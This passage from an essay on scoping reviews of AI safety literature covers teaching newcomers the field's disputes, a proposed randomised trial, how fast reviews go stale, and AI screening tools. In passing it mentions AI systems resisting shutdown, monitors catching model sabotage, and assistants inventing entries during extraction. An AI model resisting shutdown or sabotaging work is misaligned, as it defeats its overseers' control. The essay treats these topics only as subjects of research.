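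Scoping reviews might have a weaker effect than reviews by invited experts. An invited expert picks out the works that matter and connects them in a story, while scoping reviewers list every work in a table. A beginner faced with 383 rows may not know where to start, and may choose the most cited paper or the most familiar name. The study didn't cover forum posts or preprints either, so it can't show how the Shallow review has affected alignment research.

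McMahan and McFarland usefully distinguish between two groups of readers. Lawmakers and the public can often use a field's results as a "black box", without knowing how researchers reached them. Students and researchers entering the field also need to know its divisions. This seems right for settled science, such as whether people are warming the climate. The distinction works less well for AI safety, where an official may have to choose a policy before researchers agree. That official can skip most technical disputes but needs to know about any that would change the advice.

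### When to show beginners the disagreements

Teachers have good reasons to hold disagreements back at first. A student who has just learned the word "alignment" can't judge whether current methods will work on a system far more capable than people. If experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from almost zero to almost one, the student may decide that nobody knows anything, or side with whoever writes best. Some will conclude that the field isn't serious and leave. A machine learning researcher used to agreed benchmarks might leave sooner, which would be a loss if the problems matter.

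On the other hand, beginners who see only one position may not realise that other researchers dispute it. Someone who learns AI safety from a forum where most people worry about extinction may treat other harms as a distraction, while someone who learns it from an ethics course may dismiss extinction as science fiction. Either could spend several years on a thesis before meeting the main objection to it. Nanda's draft also suggests that knowing about the disagreements helps people understand the research, since alignment researchers work on such different things largely because they expect different dangers.

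The second argument seems stronger for anyone about to make a major choice, but beginners needn't start with a debate. A course could teach the main terms in the first week, then use a map of arguments to go through one dispute slowly, such as whether an AI system is likely to resist being switched off. Students would learn that researchers can disagree about one step of an argument and agree about much else, which would teach them far more than a list of famous people's estimates of the chance of doom.

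The best time to learn about the disputes also depends on the newcomer. A student needs to know about them before choosing a problem, and an official needs to know about the relevant ones before giving advice. An experienced machine learning researcher could probably start with the disputes, because many depend on questions about training and testing that the researcher already understands.

### A feasible trial

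A university or an organisation that runs introductory courses could test much of this at modest cost. It could recruit computer science students who know little about AI safety, randomly assign them to four groups, and give each group six hours over two weeks.

| Group | Material |
|---|---|
| Topic map | A scoping review sorted by topic, with definitions |
| Topic map with disputes | A shorter version of the same review, plus eight disputed claims with each side's reasons |
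| Personal overview | One researcher's selection, with opinions |
| Own search | No set reading; students use search engines and AI assistants as they like |

The three sets of reading should be equally long and draw on the same works, so that differences in the results come from how the material is presented. The fourth group is needed because a scoping review is worth recommending only if it does better than what a curious student would do without it.

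All the students would then take the same tests, matched to what newcomers need:

- **Vocabulary.** They explain 15 terms, including some with more than one meaning.
- **Who works on what.** They have 20 minutes to find three teams working on a given problem.
- **What is contested.** They sort 20 claims into those that most researchers accept and those they dispute. They also summarise both sides of one dispute, and people who hold each view mark the summary of their own side without knowing which group the student was in.
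- **What is good.** They read short descriptions of several studies and judge what these support. The organisers could use the earlier example of the eleven monitoring papers.
- **Interest.** They choose whether to sign up for a longer course.

The main comparison should be between the scores of the two topic-map groups on the test of what is contested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the organisers would need about 64 students in each group. To allow for a fifth dropping out, they should start with 80 in each, or 320 across the four groups.

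A trial of this size would be much less able to detect whether disagreement puts people off. If half the students given the plain map signed up for the longer course, the trial could reliably detect a drop only if sign-ups fell to about 29% or lower among students shown the disputes. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would require nearly 400 students in each group. A course provider with large intakes might reach that number by randomising the first week's reading for everyone who enrols.

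The organisers could also test whether people adopt the first framing they meet. In the group that sees disputes, half the students would read one side first and half would read the other side first. If their opinions afterwards tended to match the side they read first, that would support the worry about one-sided introductions. With about 32 students finishing in each half, only a large effect would show up clearly.

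A year later, the organisers should ask the students what they are working on and what the strongest objection to it is. They should also ask why people left the field instead of just counting them, because leaving after understanding the field doesn't necessarily mean the course failed.

Other newcomers would need different tasks. Officials could write half a page of advice on a proposed law, and people on each side of the relevant dispute could check whether the advice describes the dispute fairly. Machine learning researchers could each propose an experiment, and the organisers could check whether somebody had already done it. That is easier than judging whether the proposal is good, which the safety researchers in *TASTE* mostly failed to agree on.

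## Whether a review can keep up with the field

A review describes the field as it was when its team stopped searching. Nordmann and colleagues found that preregistered scoping reviews took about 80 weeks on average from registration to publication, with a range from 6 to 238. The true average is probably longer, because they could only time published reviews. They found no publication for 990 of the 2,038 plans they started with, and some of those teams were presumably still working.

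Reviewers kept an average of 5.7% of the records they found, so they discarded about 17 for each one they kept. Dividing the average number of records kept by the average number found gives a lower percentage, partly because a few very large searches dominate those averages.

### How far AI moves in 80 weeks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, reports that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Most of the tasks involve software.

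Eighty weeks is 18.4 months, or 5.1 doublings, which is about a 34-fold increase. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a team registered its plan, the best model at publication would be able to do tasks of about 34 hours. Actual growth has been close to this. The best model's horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, though METR had moved to a newer and harder set of tasks by then.

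The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That would put the growth over 80 weeks between 25-fold and 50-fold. It is less clear how well the trend applies to ordinary work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs. Using company data, Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and that the internal horizon has grown much more slowly. But even if the length of real tasks that models can complete doubled only once a year, it would nearly triple in 80 weeks.

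The gap between the last search and publication is a better measure of a review's age at publication than the time since registration, because most teams search after they register. For one 2026 scoping review of AI tools, discussed below, the gap was 58 weeks, or nearly four doublings. The team took 24 of those weeks to submit the paper, and the journal took 13 to accept it and another 21 to publish it.

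Keeping up with the field matters most for claims about what models can and can't do. "Models can't find this kind of software flaw" is a claim about particular models, and it may be false by the time anyone reads it. Conceptual arguments usually last longer because most of them don't refer to any particular model.

Results about safety methods may not hold for newer models. A monitor that catches 90% of one model's sabotage may catch far less of its successor's. Some conceptual arguments also depend on an assumption about capability, for example that people can check an AI system's work because they are better at the work than the system is. A review team can prepare for this by recording the model and test date for every result, and by marking the arguments that depend on what models can do.

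### How fast the literature grows

The literature has also grown, but how much depends on what counts as safety. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. A narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences.

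| | ETO | Conference count |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring and more | Safety of the most advanced AI and misalignment; fairness and general reliability are separate |
| Where it looks | Articles with English titles and abstracts, from any journal or repository in its database | Three conferences |
| Total | About 45,000 in 2018–2023 | 2,328 in 2019–2026 |
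| Growth | 312% from 2018 to 2023 | From 9 papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025 |
| Share of AI research | About 2% | 4.2%, and 8.3% in 2026 |

The ETO figures come from *Still a drop in the bucket*. At their growth rate of about 33% a year, the number of papers published annually rises by half during an average scoping review. A later table in ETO's Research Almanac gives American organisations 11,829 articles in 2019–2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Two people spending a minute each on every abstract would need nearly 1,900 hours in total, about a year's work for one person. ETO's own count also lags, since the update in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reaches only to 2024.

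A review can quickly become out of date. About 91% of the conference papers date from 2024 or later, after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had finished the search for *AI Safety for Everyone*. Before then, these conferences had almost no papers on scheming or on tests for dangerous capabilities, so a review of only the earlier papers would miss some topics as well as most of the papers.

### Faster reviews and living reviews

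One remedy is to do a less thorough review, but the seven rapid scoping reviews in Nordmann and colleagues' sample still took 56 weeks on average, long enough for three or four doublings. None of them included a critical appraisal. Seven reviews are too few to prove much, but appraisal is an obvious step for a hurried team to drop.

A living review is more promising. The team publishes a first version, then repeats the same search on a schedule, screens only the new records, adds those that qualify and issues a new dated version. The team should decide in advance how often to search, what sort of finding would make it rewrite a conclusion, and when to stop. If it searches every three months and needs a month to process the results, its newest information is between one and four months old. The average age, two and a half months, is shorter than one doubling period.

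However, a review has to be updated indefinitely to stay current. At the 2026 rate, the three conferences alone would supply at least 250 safety papers per update, and ETO's definition would probably bring in more than 3,000. The method can also change between updates, as it did when the AI Risk Repository came to rely on recommendations instead of searches. Categories can become outdated too. If a team adds "scheming" as a topic in its fifth version without recoding the earlier works, readers will see a sudden surge of interest, partly because the earlier works were never coded for that topic.

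Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, propose a survey in wiki form that leaves the routine work to software. Someone sets up the wiki with a scope, research questions and key references. An AI agent watches preprint servers, conferences and benchmark leaderboards, and adds a summary of each new result within hours. Experts correct the categories, compare methods and deal with conflicting interpretations. The site records who or what made each change. Contributors can try out different categories in a separate branch, which joins the main version after review and a vote. Every few months, the site saves a fixed copy for citation.

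Lin and colleagues call this an experimental idea and report no trial of it. The voting would be awkward in AI safety. Contributors can probably agree on how to group image-recognition models, but those who think extinction is the main risk may never agree on categories with those who think it is a distraction. A vote would then show only which group had more members on the site. It would be better to keep both branches permanently, with a note on where they differ.

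### What automated tools can do

Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues carried out a scoping review of AI tools for reviewers, *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (2026). They searched four databases in February 2025 and looked for grey literature that April. The 222 articles they included cover 65 tools, plus 25 open-source models and algorithms. Of these articles, 62% covered screening titles and abstracts, 26% extracting data and 19% searching. More than half appeared in 2024, and 70 studied OpenAI's GPT models.

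The review by Harasgama and colleagues doesn't show how often these tools are right, which a team would want to know before deciding whether to use one. It includes 70 studies that tested GPT models, for example, but readers can't tell from it how well the models performed. Many of the studies in the review report recall, the share of relevant papers that a tool finds, but Harasgama and colleagues don't combine the scores or judge which studies are sound. They list the lack of appraisal as a limitation.

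Existing research gives some guidance on particular stages of a review. Older machine learning tools have been tested thoroughly for ranking likely papers first for screening, and early evidence suggests that general language models equal or beat specialised ones at most tasks. Harasgama and colleagues found no study that compared language models with the traditional tools, only one randomised trial, and just nine studies that measured how much screening work a tool saved. Most tools were built for biomedical systematic reviews, where trials follow a standard format, and few studies looked at mixed fields such as public health. The AI safety literature, which includes proofs, essays and forum posts, is even less like biomedical trials than those fields are.

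The evidence on extraction is less reassuring. The AI assistants used in the MIT mapping of safety measures missed some measures and invented others. Current models may do much better, because that was in 2025 and the studies in Harasgama and colleagues' review of the tools are older still. That review lags behind its subject, as do the reviews the tools are supposed to speed up.

Even an accurate screening tool can mislead a team that is looking for gaps. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are relevant, and a tool lets the team skip 7,000 records while finding 95 of the 100. The five missed papers matter little if they are scattered across large topics, but if all five are about AI welfare, the team may report that nobody works on it. This is a realistic worry because the conference count found only two papers on AI welfare among 2,328, and a tool is most likely to miss papers with unusual vocabulary.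 Before claiming a gap, a team should search for that topic by hand.

Software has made very large maps of the literature possible. A cheap language model sorted 55,794 abstracts, more than two students could have read in a summer, and the authors published its reasoning for each paper so that anyone can check it. They left out a score for relevance to existential risk because they found that models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it too.

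### When anyone can produce a survey

Language models also let people write surveys they have barely thought about. In *Attention Authors* (October 2025), arXiv announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv said that language models had made such papers quick to write, and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

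Lin and colleagues had already tried to measure the surge in surveys by collecting 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The number of these papers rose every year, and faster after ChatGPT's release. So did their scores from software that detects AI-written text. Lin and colleagues found more than five reviews of one technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, that appeared within about a month. Surveys on similar topics shared under 40% of their references before 2022 and over 60% afterwards.

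The shared references are suggestive, but the samples are small, and independent authors may cite the same works simply because a few papers on language models became famous. Detection software also makes mistakes. The stronger point is that readers gain little from a fifth survey of a subject if it cites mostly the same papers as the first four and adds no criticism, and they have to spend time finding that out. Lin and colleagues also fear that a large number of surveys will make a topic look well studied when it isn't.

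They want authors to disclose their use of AI, reviewers to demand new insight from surveys, and someone to set up a respected outlet for good surveys. Their article is a position paper, so arXiv's rule would apply to it too.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) points out that arXiv gave no quantitative evidence for its rule. Two detection methods did find AI-written text more often in reviews than in other papers. But reviews are so much less common that AI-written papers of other kinds outnumber AI-written reviews by almost six to one. The rule could also cut the Computers and Society category by half. That category includes much of the work on AI ethics and governance, so the rule may affect the less technical parts of AI safety most.

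A year later arXiv went further and limited everyone to two submissions a month. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on human moderators' time rather than the pace of research. This is a fair complaint about a cap that treats good and bad papers alike, but it is less persuasive against the rule on reviews, since an unchecked survey can mislead far more readers than an ordinary paper.

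In AI safety, the rule delays good surveys, because a team can no longer post one on arXiv's computer science pages while a journal considers it. Harasgama and colleagues waited 13 weeks for acceptance, which is nearly one doubling period. The rule also scatters the literature. Stanford's library, for instance, invites Stanford authors to post such papers in the Stanford Digital Repository instead, so later reviewers who search only arXiv will find fewer of them.

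### Whether speed makes judgement matter more

Faster mapping could make the lack of appraisal less of a problem. A team that saves 1,000 hours on screening could spend them reading the most important papers closely. Some checking has also become easier. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger reports a search for counterexamples to results in mathematics papers on arXiv. The search found major errors in 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026 but only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. Many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the fall, although the later figure represents only two papers.

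Safety research has proofs that AI could check in this way, but many of its disputes are about what an experiment shows or whether an argument is good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI judges had weak results in *TASTE* as well. So far, AI has sped up finding and sorting papers more than deciding which ones to believe.

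The map also becomes less reliable when papers are easy to produce. A count of papers used to be decent evidence of what researchers cared about, because each paper took somebody months of work. If a person can produce one in an afternoon, fifty papers on a topic may reflect the interest of a single enthusiast. In the monitoring example, someone could add a hundred near-copies of the ten weak papers within a week, and the chart would look more convincing. For these reasons, faster mapping probably makes the lack of judgement about papers' quality a bigger problem, except where a machine can check the answer.

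Researchers could test this by drawing random samples of safety papers from 2022 and 2026, removing the dates and names, and asking two readers to decide separately whether each paper's results support its main claim. With about 80 papers from each year, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in unsupported claims from 20% to 40%. The readers would recognise some papers by the models they mention, so the blinding would be imperfect.

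Reviewers could then redraw each year's map without the unsupported papers, using larger samples for the smaller topics. If the ranking of topics and the list of gaps hardly changed in either year, a fast map without appraisal would be good enough for most purposes. If the 2026 map changed much more than the 2022 one, reviewers should use the hours they save to read the papers.
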